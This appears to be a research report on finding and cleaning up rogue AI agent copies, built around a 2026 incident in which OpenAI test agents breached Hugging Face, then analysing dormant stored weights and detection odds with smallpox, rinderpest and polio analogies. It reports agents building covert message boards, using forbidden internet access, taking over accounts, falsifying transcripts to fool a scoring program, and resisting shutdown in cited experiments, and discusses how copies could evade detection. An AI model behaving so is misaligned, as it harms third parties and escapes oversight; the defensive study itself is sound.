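Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. The report's date seems more reliable because OpenAI wrote the report after finishing a much fuller reconstruction.

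The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face until 20 July. Either date could be given for when OpenAI recognised the intrusion, depending on whether the alert alone counts as recognition.

### Noticed early, understood late

| Trace | Began | Who held it | Who noticed, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes between agents | 12 May | OpenAI | An internal team, around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
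| Internet access | 26 May | OpenAI | The same team, at about the same time | Short |
| Administrator takeover | 26 June | OpenAI | Incident responders, 5 July | 9 days |
| Overloaded package store | 4 July | OpenAI | Monitoring system, 5 July | Within a day |
| New message board | 8 July | OpenAI | Incident responders, by 20 July | Up to 12 days |
| Commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July | Within 2 days |
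| Stolen credentials in an outside account | By 11 July | The account's host | OpenAI, 20 July | At least 9 days |

Someone at OpenAI knew about the message board and the forbidden internet access almost two months before the company understood what was happening. On 27 June, responders linked the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the breakdown in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the agents' communication mattered. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

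The formula for the chance of discovery had three factors: a trace exists, somebody records it, and somebody recognises it. A clean-up needs a fourth, that the person who recognises the trace can get someone to act on it. Stopping the June run alone would probably not have prevented the intrusion, which came from new runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. The company would also have had to work out why its agents kept building message boards.

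OpenAI recognised its agents' role nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, 55 days after they first accessed the internet, and 69 days after the first note. The 55-day figure is the most relevant to a search for rogue copies because it counts from 26 May, when the agents began using the internet through a route OpenAI had not intended. Hugging Face noticed an intruder in less than two days, much faster than the 14-day median in Mandiant's investigations.

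### Each company had half the evidence

Hugging Face used language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company built a technical timeline of about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside machine and matched them with its own platform logs.

The outside machine was a container that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and the agents had taken it over as a base for the attack. Its logs seem to have been valuable. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives 3,779 actions for 9 July and 1,135 for 10 July, so about 28% of the total came before the agents ran any commands on Hugging Face's servers. A victim that could examine only its own machines would probably have missed most of that activity.

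Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible, although it already had one clue. On 10 July its website had rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Its investigation also found the network name of OpenAI's package store, but it is unclear when anyone realised what this meant.

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later it wrote again, because it had found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had saved in an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. It had also found the same outside account. The companies then realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's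 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

A clean-up team could look for such matches deliberately by asking victims and AI companies to add the credentials, account names and server names they had found to a shared database. In this case the match happened because OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials. It might have taken much longer if OpenAI had contacted only the users they belonged to.

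### Files in public view

The agents also left material in public places. They stored credentials and results in an account at a file-hosting company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and in public datasets on Hugging Face itself. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company, found two public repositories that the agents had used to pass on files, and its automated monitoring catalogued their contents and change history. In September, outside researchers used public material to rebuild more than 80,000 payloads, the code and data that the agents had sent.

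Outsiders can investigate material in public storage without a court order or the developer's permission, but they may not recognise it while the agents are still active. HiddenLayer published its analysis on 31 July, 18 days after Hugging Face locked the agents out.

A program that the agents installed on Hugging Face's servers fetched new commands from one of the public datasets every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day from each server it ran on. Such regular traffic is easy to spot in network records if someone is looking for it, but the destination would not have seemed suspicious because Hugging Face's own servers were connecting to Hugging Face's own website.

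Leftover files can also help other agents. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. A clean-up that stopped the agents but left such files in place would help any copy it had missed, or a new model with no connection to the first. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

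### What the agents' own records were worth

Wijk and colleagues had much better records than a clean-up team could normally expect. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 took part in the attack. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

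Even with these records, they couldn't explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. By early that morning, all eleven of the agents they considered the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. They suspect some outside process killed the runs. Hugging Face did not lock out the remaining agents until the 13th. noze's daily counts fell from 7,677 actions on 11 July to 3,892 and then 1,130. An observer who saw only those counts might have credited Hugging Face's defences with the whole decline.

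At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, were also wrong, because an agent had made a tool appear to run one command when it had run another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. Both findings may be true, because a log can accurately record a false output. Either way, a reader of the log would be misled. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones.

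In the observed cases, the agents considered altering transcripts to fool the program that would score their test, not people. Rogue copies trying to survive would have more reason to deceive human investigators, so their records may be less truthful than these transcripts.

The material was far too much for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one graph, and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents they were studying. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents involved.

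Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected to the choice of model in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* and to the narrow scope OpenAI had set. The objection to the model seems right for a clean-up, because a model that judged copies of itself too leniently would be less likely to recognise them. A team could check the results with a different developer's model. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 for its own analysis, but it did so because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack logs.

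The message boards also provide some evidence that copies of the same model have similar habits. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but agents set up a new board within about a day of OpenAI restarting its tests. A few hours later another agent, unaware of that board, started the one that became the main board. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents were using the earlier boards, and found that the training had reinforced this kind of unofficial communication. Investigators who had caught one copy of such a model could therefore look for similar boards in other shared services.

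### Two slower discoveries

Two other incidents in 2026 took longer to come to light. One involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The activity took place in June and became known in August, one to three months later.

The other involved attempts against a Canadian archive in May and June, which the AI research organisation Transluce reported on in September, two to five months later. It is uncertain who or what was responsible. The case is an example of a long detection delay if an AI agent was behind it, and otherwise of how easily outsiders can mistake other activity for an agent's.

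These delays are longer than Hugging Face's, but three cases are far too few for an average. Like the figures for ordinary intrusions, the delays cover only incidents that someone discovered. The Hugging Face case was also unusually easy to notice, because hundreds of agents attacked the same company over a single weekend.

### Did any copy get away?

An agent can act on a distant server while its weights stay where they are, and the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident fit that pattern. OpenAI's list of events from 20 April to 20 July includes stolen credentials, source code and test files, but no transfer of model weights out of the company. This is only moderate evidence that none left, because the list covers only what OpenAI considered the key events. The agents also read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July, so it is reasonable to ask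 whether they could have reached the weights.

Records of outgoing traffic would be better evidence. The internal model's size is not public, but a weights file as large as GLM-5.2's, at one byte per parameter, would be about a thousand times as large as the 731 MB test file that the agents downloaded on 12 July. Such a transfer should stand out if OpenAI kept complete records of the data leaving its research systems. Wijk and colleagues could not settle the question because the extent of the security compromise was outside their scope. Anthropic said directly that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" in the company's own incidents that summer.

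OpenAI gives more detail about whether its agents kept running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal model's family was shut down and its weights locked. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and models derived from it. But on 29 July it found another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family that had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down.

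OpenAI owned the machines and had every reason to find all the versions, yet it missed one for six days. This may be because the checkpoint got little traffic and so left few records. The delay doesn't mean that a rogue agent was using it. But the episode is the closest thing to a real test of a claim that no copies remain, and the first version of that claim was wrong.

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had removed the attacker from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. SANS, a security training organisation, says the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. Rebuilding is better evidence that an attacker is gone than a search that finds nothing, because it can remove programs that investigators haven't found. But OpenAI's agents were still active inside OpenAI then, and three days later gained further access there. A victim can therefore be right that its own systems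 are clean while the agents that attacked it are still running elsewhere.

Investigators could also mistake leftover programs for surviving agents. Some agents had set up programs that sent information back to the message board after the agents had stopped. Traffic from such a program would be a good reason to examine the machine, but it wouldn't prove that a copy was still running.

### Agents that didn't need to pay for anything

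All these agents ran on hardware and electricity that OpenAI provided. They did not need to rent servers, earn money or pay anyone, so the case provides no evidence about whether investigators could find a population through its electricity use, rental accounts or payments. It provides only limited evidence about whether they could find one through the computing power it steals. The agents took over other people's machines, but they used them to run commands and move data, while the models stayed at OpenAI. The owners of those machines would not have seen the busy GPUs and large weights files that a full copy would need.

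The network traces and the victims' records are a better test, but other rogue copies could take more or less time to notice than these agents did. The agents were noisy enough to break the package store and did little to hide from people, so a small number of careful copies could take much longer to find. But OpenAI was deliberately running a hacking test, which may have made the early alerts look less alarming than the same scanning would have looked on a hospital's network.

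Stopping the agents was also much easier than stopping a surviving population would be, because they were running on OpenAI's own systems. The company's responders began stopping them about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. If copies had been running from their own weights on hijacked servers, investigators would have had to find each server and get its owner to act.

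## Copies that are stored and do not run

If investigators can't find a server by its power use, bills or traffic, the copy they are looking for may not be running. A dormant copy is only a set of files, stored as patterns of magnetised spots on a hard drive or of electric charge in flash memory (used in memory sticks and solid-state drives, or SSDs).

The weights take up most of the space in a stored copy. The 54 GB of weights for the 27-billion-parameter model would fit on a 64 GB memory stick, and those for GLM-5.2, at one byte per parameter, would fit on a 1 TB portable drive. The software that runs the model takes up several more gigabytes, while the harness and the agent's notes may need only a few megabytes.

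### What storage costs

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, charges about 2.3 cents per GB a month for ordinary storage. Its cheapest archive storage costs about a tenth of a cent, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*, but customers wait 12 to 48 hours to get their data back.

| Stored weights | Size | Ordinary storage, per month | Archive storage, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
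| 27 billion parameters, two bytes each | 54 GB | $1.24 | $0.05 |
| 122 billion parameters, compressed | 119 GB | $2.74 | $0.12 |
| GLM-5.2, one byte per parameter | 744 GB | $17.11 | $0.74 |
| GLM-5.2, two bytes per parameter | 1,488 GB | $34.22 | $1.47 |

Storing the smallest of these files in the archive would cost 64 cents a year, compared with about $24,000 a year to run the same model on a rented H100. A copy in the cloud still leaves a record, because the archive customer has an account, a payment method and an invoice. But a charge of five cents a month wouldn't stand out to anyone looking through payments, and companies archive far larger files every day.

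A copy stored on a disk in a drawer uses no electricity and costs nothing to keep. The only evidence outside the building may be a record of the disk's purchase and any trace left by the original transfer, and both could be years old by the time anyone looks.

### How stored copies disappear

The main threat to a copy in rented storage is an unpaid bill. When AWS suspends an account, the customer can't reach the data, but AWS doesn't delete it immediately and keeps charging for it, according to David C's answer on the company's support forum, *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*. Another forum answer, *account suspension timeline*, says the account closes 30 days after suspension and is terminated 90 days later, and the customer can reopen it during those 90 days. After that, AWS has irreversibly deleted any remaining data, according to a University of Iowa warning to its cloud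 users.

If a clean-up froze a population's money, AWS would start deleting the copies stored there about four months after suspending the accounts. Those copies are also evidence, so investigators would need to ask cloud companies early on to preserve the contents of accounts with unpaid bills.

Free accounts can expire if nobody uses them. Google reserves the right to delete a personal account and its data after two years of inactivity, though not an account that an employer or school set up. Reading one email counts as activity, so occasional logins can keep the account open much longer, but each login creates a new record.

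Drive failure is a much smaller threat. The storage company Backblaze reports that 1.36% of a sample of about 344,000 of its hard drives failed in 2025. Its lifetime failure rate is 1.30% a year, which would give a drive an 88% chance of lasting ten years. These drives were running in data centres, so the figures are only a rough guide to a disk on a shelf, which wears less but may not start after years of disuse. In cloud storage, a single drive failure hardly matters because the provider keeps the data in several places.

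Flash memory slowly loses its charge without power. The industry standard requires a consumer SSD to keep its data for one year at 30°C, and VAST Data's *Risk of Data Retention on Solid State Devices Stored Without Power* gives three months at 40°C for enterprise server drives. Dell's *PowerEdge* guidance recommends powering such drives on for at least three weeks every two and a half months.

A copy on an unplugged SSD can last longer than a few months. AnandTech's *The Truth About SSD Data Retention* explains that the standard applies to a drive that has taken all the writing its manufacturer rated it for. A drive that someone filled once with weights and put away has barely any wear. Tom's Hardware's *Unpowered SSD endurance investigation finds severe data loss and performance issues* describes an enthusiast's test of cheap SSDs left without power for two years. A nearly new drive kept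 all its data, while one that had taken more than four times its rated amount of writing had four corrupt files. Two drives are very little evidence, but the results are consistent with how wear affects flash memory.

Copies on other people's machines also disappear when the owner deletes unfamiliar files or gets rid of the machine. If owners replace their computers every four years on average and wipe the old ones, about a quarter of these copies would be lost each year. However, people often move all their files to the new machine, including ones they have forgotten about. A company's backup system may also have copied the weights with the rest of a server, so a clean-up team that deletes the original has to check the backups too.

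### How long at least one copy would last

Suppose that a population leaves n stored copies and that each has the same constant loss rate r, whatever the cause. The chance that a particular copy still exists after t years is e^(−rt). If the losses are independent, the chance that all of them have gone is (1 − e^(−rt))^n, and so:

P(at least one copy remains) = 1 − (1 − e^(−rt))^n

With r = 0.3, about 26% of the copies disappear each year. Nobody has measured this rate for rogue AI copies. It is plausible for files on machines that people replace every few years, but far too high for a disk that nobody disturbs.

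| Copies at the start (r = 0.3) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 92% | 40% | 2% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% | 22% |

If a clean-up team waited for the chance that at least one copy survives to fall to 5%, it would wait ten years if there were one copy to start with, about 18 years if there were ten and 25 years if there were a hundred. The loss rate affects the wait much more than the number of copies does. Starting with ten times as many copies adds less than eight years, while halving the loss rate doubles the wait.

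Stored copies often do not fail independently. Ten copies in one cloud account all disappear when that account closes. Separate drives can also fail for related reasons. Backblaze had 1,073 ageing drives of one model in the same part of a data centre, and they were failing at 10.29% a year in late 2025, perhaps because of vibration. The rate for another model reached 16.95% while the company and the manufacturer were working on the drive's firmware, its built-in software.

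Suppose the loss rate of 0.3 consists of 0.2 for causes that affect one copy at a time and 0.1 for an event that destroys all of them. Each copy is as likely to disappear as before, but the chance that at least one of ten remains after five years falls from 92% to 60%, and the chance after ten years falls from 40% to 28%.

For a given average loss rate, differences between storage locations make it more likely that at least one copy survives. Suppose nine copies have a loss rate of 0.33 per year and the tenth, on a disk that nobody disturbs, has a rate of 0.03. The average is 0.3, and the chance that at least one copy remains is 82% after ten years and 55% after twenty. A team that estimated r from the copies it had seen disappear would badly underestimate how long the last one could survive, because most of its data would come from the short-lived copies.

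### A file cannot start itself

A stored file does nothing until a timer on a running machine, a person, or another agent loads it into memory and runs it.

A timer that starts a stored copy needs a machine that is switched on, though that machine can be far too small to run the model. The machine has an owner, uses a little electricity and holds an entry for the scheduled task. If the timer runs on a cloud service, there is also an account and a log. If a person is meant to start the copy, that person knows about it and is a potential witness. If another agent is meant to start it, that agent has to be running already, so it leaves the same traces as any active copy.

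A stored copy could leave no trace only if it had none of these arrangements. To run again, it would then depend on someone who doesn't yet know about it, such as a person who buys a second-hand disk and becomes curious. Even that person might not bring back the original agent, because loading the weights into an ordinary chat program would produce a model that answers questions, without the agent's harness or notes.

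*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that an agent running in a lab would not necessarily have escaped if its model's weights were taken out of the lab. If the agent's goals concerned only itself, a copy's success or failure might not matter to the original.

*How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which some models interfered with attempts to shut them down, and did so more often when the prompt told them that the computer held their only copy. The paper takes this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to copies, which would affect how likely one agent is to restart another. The experiments are weak evidence that an agent would restart a stored copy, because they measured resistance to shutdown and the result depended on the wording of the prompt.

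The danger from a stored copy depends on whether someone restarts it before it disappears. If the yearly rates of restarting (w) and disappearance (r) stay constant, the chance that someone restarts a given copy in time is w / (w + r). As an illustration, let w be 0.01. With r = 0.3, the chance is about 3% for one copy and 28% for at least one of ten. With r = 0.03, it is 25% for one copy and 94% for at least one of ten. Even copies that people rarely restart could therefore matter if they last for decades.

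### What waking leaves behind, and what no longer works

Once a stored copy starts running, it needs hardware and electricity again and leaves the same traces as any active copy. Its retrieval from storage may also be recorded. AWS bills requests to restore files from its deepest archive, and under its *Amazon S3* pricing rules, the customer pays for a temporary copy of the file as well as the archived original. Account holders can turn on more detailed logging of these requests, but a rogue copy's account might not have that logging enabled.

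Companies sometimes retrieve archives that nobody has opened for years for audits and lawsuits, so a retrieval is not suspicious in itself. It would be more informative if the same account rented GPUs a day or two later. A cloud company could look for that pattern in records it already has, though it would also find customers returning to an old AI project. If the weights were on an unplugged disk, the only early record would be on the computer that read it. Windows, for example, keeps a list of the storage devices that users have connected.

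The longer a copy stays in storage, the fewer of its payment cards, accounts and keys will still work. Cards usually expire within five years, account owners or their banks may close the accounts, and companies may revoke the keys. A company could learn that a copy has returned by keeping a list of the keys revoked in the clean-up and raising an alert when someone tries to use one. This costs little, and the list would remain useful for as long as the company kept it.

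Old software is less of an obstacle. New GPUs may need newer drivers than the stored software supports, and websites the harness used will have changed. But a capable model can often fix these problems, as Zhou and Freeman's tests on different types of hardware suggest.

A stored model also stops improving while others get better. Air and colleagues found a large jump in replication ability between two Claude models released nine months apart. A copy stored with the older model's abilities and restarted nine months later would have faced defenders who could use the newer one. Many of the security weaknesses it could exploit when it was stored would also have fixes by then.

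Delay can help a stored copy. Hardware gets cheaper, so a model that needs a data-centre GPU today may run on an ordinary home computer in ten years. Defenders may also become less watchful. If companies and governments dismantle their monitoring a few years after a clean-up, an outdated copy could still be capable enough to keep running.

### Searching storage for known weights

Investigators could use file fingerprints to search storage for a copy's weights without waiting for the copy to run. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. Technology companies already find known images of child abuse by comparing fingerprints, although many use a kind that tolerates small changes to the image.

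To search for an escaped model, its developer would first calculate the fingerprint of each weights file. It could share the fingerprints with storage companies without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint. The companies could check only large files. A hard drive that reads 200 MB a second would take four and a half minutes to read 54 GB. Some companies already hold fingerprints to detect damaged files.

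Checking stored files for a match with a model's weights would be most useful when the developer keeps those weights private. Nobody outside the developer and its hosting partners should have them, so a match would be very strong evidence of theft. It would also give investigators an account, an upload date and an internet address.

Finding nothing would be much weaker evidence. The search covers only exact copies that the company can read:

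- **Altered files.** Users routinely compress weights or train a model further, and both change the fingerprint. So does damage from a failing drive. Searchers could add the fingerprints of common compressed versions. They could also compare a sample of the numbers in a suspicious file with the original, because further training often changes most of them only slightly, but this takes much more work.
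- **Encrypted files.** Cloud companies offer several forms of encryption. If the company holds the key, it can still read the file, provided the law and its contracts allow it. If only the customer has the key, the company sees meaningless data.
- **Private disks.** A storage company can't search a disk in someone's home or a server in an office. Police would normally need a warrant, which means that they would already need some reason to suspect that particular place.

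Suppose that companies taking part in the search hold 40 of 100 stored copies, and that half of those 40 are exact and readable. The search would find 20 copies and miss 80. It would still be worth doing, because each match could lead to other accounts, but the team couldn't assume it had found nearly all the copies. No one seems to have published results from such a search for model weights, so the real proportions are unknown.

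*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reaches a similar judgement about leaks. If only a limited group has received a dangerous model's weights, authorities might be able to stop the weights from spreading, but verifying that nobody in the group had made another copy would be extremely difficult. Investigators could recover every disk they knew about and still not know whether someone had copied one of them, because copying a file doesn't change the original.

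### When the weights are public

A search for weights is almost useless if the population runs on an open-weight model, because a very large number of machines lawfully hold the same weights. If 100,000 people had the model and 20 of them unknowingly held a dormant rogue copy, only one match in 5,000 would be relevant.

Altered weights wouldn't show that a stored copy is rogue either. Air and colleagues point out that further training can remove an open-weight model's safety training, but many people also train these models for ordinary purposes. An unusual version becomes a useful lead only once investigators have found it in one rogue copy and can look for it elsewhere.

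For an open-weight model, the evidence is in the files other than the weights. A harness may contain instructions to keep running or to acquire new machines. Notes may describe past tasks, other copies or where money is kept. Stolen keys and passwords are probably the best thing to search for, because each belongs to a victim who can confirm the theft. A company could search its own servers for keys known to be stolen. Encryption would limit this search too.

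An agent's harness, notes and keys are much harder to find by size than its weights. The weights would be among the largest files on most computers, while the other files together could be smaller than a photograph. Each agent's notes will also be different, so a fingerprint of one agent's notes can't be used to find another's.

Deleting the weights from a machine during a clean-up achieves little if the harness remains, since anyone who restarts the harness can have it download the same model again. If investigators remove the harness, notes and keys but leave the weights, they leave only a file that thousands of other people also have. A dormant copy of this kind can therefore consist of a few small files, which would cost almost nothing to store anywhere.

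### Smallpox and rinderpest in storage

Stored viruses are the closest precedent for AI copies that have stopped spreading but remain in storage. A virus in a sealed vial can't start an outbreak unless someone opens the vial, just as a file can't run itself.

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the virus. On 1 July 2014, a scientist preparing to move his laboratory from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland found cardboard boxes that weren't his in a shared cold room. According to a review by the FDA (2016), the US agency whose laboratories used the room, the boxes held 327 vials from about 1946 to 1964, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. CNN's *Tests show smallpox virus found in forgotten NIH storage room is alive* (2014) reported that at least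 two of the six contained viable virus.

The vials had survived for at least 50 years, and nobody had noticed them in the 34 years since eradication. The FDA found that no single person was responsible for the cold room. The agency had not made a complete inventory of its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003 when the United States introduced stricter rules on dangerous pathogens. The vials were found because of the move. Forgotten weights on a company's server might also be found when the company replaces the server, provided someone looks at the files before wiping the disk.

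Rinderpest, a cattle disease eradicated in 2011, shows how far a deliberate effort can reduce the number of places that store a virus. In a survey of 150 countries that year, 44 laboratories said they had material containing the virus. *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication* (Budke, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) reports that 14 institutes were known to hold such material by 2021. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO, 2024) counted 12 in 2024.

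The counts depended on what the laboratories knew and were willing to report. When Budke and colleagues interviewed representatives of 11 of the 14 institutes, several directors didn't know exactly what rinderpest material they had. Two of the six institutes without international approval had no plans to destroy or hand over their stocks. The researchers also searched 21 databases of scientific literature for holders that had not come forward. They found none, but the search could find only laboratories that published their work.

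Staff at one approved facility were studying a sample's genes for another reason when they found that it contained rinderpest instead of the related virus it was supposed to hold. The sample had probably been contaminated in the late 1990s. An inventory of labels would have missed this, much as a fingerprint search would miss a stored copy whose weights had been altered.

Eight facilities have international approval to keep rinderpest material. The rules in *Designation of Facilities Holding Rinderpest Virus Containing Material* (2026), a draft resolution of the World Organisation for Animal Health, require each facility to keep an up-to-date inventory, report every year, accept inspections and work towards holding less material. Facilities may keep vaccines and what is needed to make them, but should destroy everything else.

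After an AI clean-up, investigators would probably keep some copies, since they might need one to study the agent's habits or to recognise its network traffic. A list of these copies would be useful, because without it a later team that found one wouldn't know whether it was a survivor or evidence from the first investigation.

Weights would be much harder to account for than rinderpest. Laboratories need equipment and trained staff to grow a virus, while anyone with a computer can copy a 54 GB file in minutes. The 2011 survey could start with veterinary laboratories, but there is no similar list of places where someone might store a file. Smallpox becomes more dangerous with time in one respect, because most countries stopped vaccinating and fewer people are immune. A stored AI model instead falls behind newer ones, so an old copy should be easier to contain if defenders are still looking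 for it.

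## What can be inferred from silence

After a clean-up, months may pass without anyone finding another copy. That could mean that none are left, or that the remaining ones are too few or too quiet to notice. The silence is stronger evidence that none are left the more likely investigators were to find a surviving copy.

### Small populations take much longer to find

Suppose investigators have a 0.1% chance each month of finding any particular active copy. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. If there are N copies and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one find within t months is:

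P(at least one find) = 1 − 0.999^(N × t)

This reaches 95% when N × t is about 3,000.

| Active copies | Chance of a find in one month | Time until a find is 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9 days |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3 months |
| 100 | 10% | 2.5 years |
| 10 | 1% | 25 years |
| 1 | 0.1% | 250 years |

If investigators find no copies in three months, that is good evidence against a population of 1,000 but almost none against a population of ten, which they would have had only a 3% chance of noticing in that time.

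The formula assumes that each copy's chance of escaping notice is independent of the others'. But copies with the same weights and harness might all end up on the same kind of machine. If there is a 50% chance that investigators monitor that kind of machine, and they can't see any of the copies otherwise, the probability of finding a copy never exceeds 50%, even with 1,000 copies and a century of monitoring.

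How many copies stay hidden also depends on whether finding one leads to others. If 1,000 copies all share an account or a message board, the first find could expose the whole population within about three months. If they form 50 separate groups of 20, and finding one copy exposes only its own group, about 90 copies would remain after ten years. If every copy is isolated, about 890 would remain, but investigators would still be finding roughly one a month, so they would know they hadn't finished.

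### From silence to a probability

Surveillance sensitivity is the probability that, if a population exists, monitoring finds it in a given period. The middle column of the table above gives the monthly sensitivity for each population size.

Bayes' rule turns sensitivity into a probability that survivors exist. If there are no survivors, a month without a find is certain (leaving aside false alarms). If there are survivors and the monthly sensitivity is s, it has probability 1 − s. So after n silent months:

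Odds that survivors exist = starting odds × (1 − s)^n

With even starting odds and a sensitivity of 20%, each silent month multiplies the odds of survivors by 0.8. The probability of survivors falls from 50% to 21% after six months, 6% after a year and 1% after 21 months.

| Starting probability of survivors | Monthly sensitivity | Silent months needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 11 |
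| 50% | 20% | 21 |
| 90% | 20% | 31 |
| 50% | 5% | 90 |
| 50% | 1% | 458 |

People who disagree strongly about the starting probability would still reach 1% within 20 months of each other. Disagreement about sensitivity matters much more, because reaching 1% takes almost six years longer at 5% sensitivity than at 20%.

Investigators will rarely know the sensitivity exactly. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. After 21 silent months, the probability of survivors is 25%, whereas it would be 1% if they knew the sensitivity was 20%. It takes about 16 years of silence to reach 1%. Using the average sensitivity, 11%, would wrongly suggest a wait of 40 months. The average is misleading because a long silence rules out survivors that are easy to find much faster than those that are hard to find.

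### The limit that dormant copies set

These calculations treat every surviving population as active. Now divide the 50% starting probability of survivors into 45 percentage points for populations with active copies and 5 for populations that consist only of dormant copies, which monitoring can't see. The other 50 points are for no survivors at all. Each silent month reduces the 45 points but leaves the 5 untouched:

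P(survivors) = (45 × 0.8^n + 5) / (45 × 0.8^n + 5 + 50)

| Silent months | All survivors active | 5 points for dormant copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 21% | 25% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 14% |
| 21 | 0.9% | 9.8% |
| 60 | below 0.001% | 9.1% |

However long the silence lasts, the probability never falls below 5/55, or about 9%. The chance of a dormant population rises from 5% to about 9% because the silence rules out active populations but not dormant ones.

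This is the main limit on any certification of absence, a formal finding, at a stated confidence, that no population above a stated size remains. Investigators can make up for low sensitivity by monitoring more or waiting longer. But even if monitoring found every active copy in the first month, the probability of survivors would still be 9%. To lower it to 1%, investigators would have to start with a probability of about 0.5% for dormant copies instead of 5%, and the evidence for that would have to come from a source other than monitoring, such as notes that show where copies were stored.

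The 5 points are an assumption, and a sceptic could reasonably choose another figure. One point would give a floor of 2%, and ten points a floor of 17%. Investigators can't use the silence to choose between these figures, because it would be the same under any of them. The floor also assumes that stored copies neither disappear nor restart. Storage fails and restarted copies become visible, so the probability could fall further, but probably over years or decades.

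### What a clean sample shows

Investigators could inspect a random sample of machines instead of waiting for copies to reveal themselves. If a share p of all machines hold a copy, the chance that n randomly chosen machines are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 machines, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%. A clean sample of 3,000 is therefore evidence, at 95% confidence, that no more than about one machine in 1,000 holds a copy.

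Among ten million machines, that still allows 10,000 copies. To rule out a population as small as ten, investigators would have to inspect about 2.6 million machines and find no copies.

If inspectors recognise only half of the copies on the machines they check, the same clean sample is consistent with as many as 20,000 copies. The sample is also no longer random if owners can refuse inspection, because someone who knowingly hosts a copy is unlikely to agree. Inspectors can examine disks as well as running programs, so sampling could find dormant copies that monitoring would miss.

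Animal health authorities deal with this problem by stating in advance how much infection a survey must be able to detect, a level called the design prevalence. For two cattle diseases, *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* uses a design prevalence of 0.2% of herds, taken from the 2010 international animal health code. If about 1,500 randomly sampled herds all came back clean on a perfect test, the survey would meet that standard at 95% confidence, although a few infected herds could remain. A certificate that AI copies are absent would also need a stated threshold, and the work would grow quickly as the threshold fell.

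### Polio and the three-year rule

Polio experts have had to judge for decades what an absence of reported cases means, because most people infected with poliovirus have no symptoms. Type 1, the only wild type still circulating, paralyses about one in 200 of the people without immunity whom it infects. If health workers look only for paralysed children, the virus has to infect about 600 people without immunity before there is a 95% chance of at least one case of paralysis.

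*Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (Eichner and Dietz, 1996) simulated how long poliovirus could spread without causing a case. In a population of 200,000, the probability of silent infections could still be as high as 38% after two years without a case. It took more than three years without a case to be 95% certain that the virus had gone. Even after five years, the probability of silent transmission could be between 0.1% and 1%.

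Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, found that gaps in surveillance could greatly reduce confidence that transmission had stopped. A model that assumes health services report every paralysed child may therefore overstate that confidence. The virus could also circulate for a long time without cases if vaccination kept immunity just below the level needed to stop it. In Israel in 2013, sewage tests detected poliovirus although doctors had seen no cases.

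For many years, a region had to go three years without detecting wild poliovirus before it could be certified free of it. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling* traces this rule to the Americas, which were certified in 1994 after three years without a case, and describes simulations as additional support. The rule therefore rested on one region's experience and on simulations that assumed perfect reporting.

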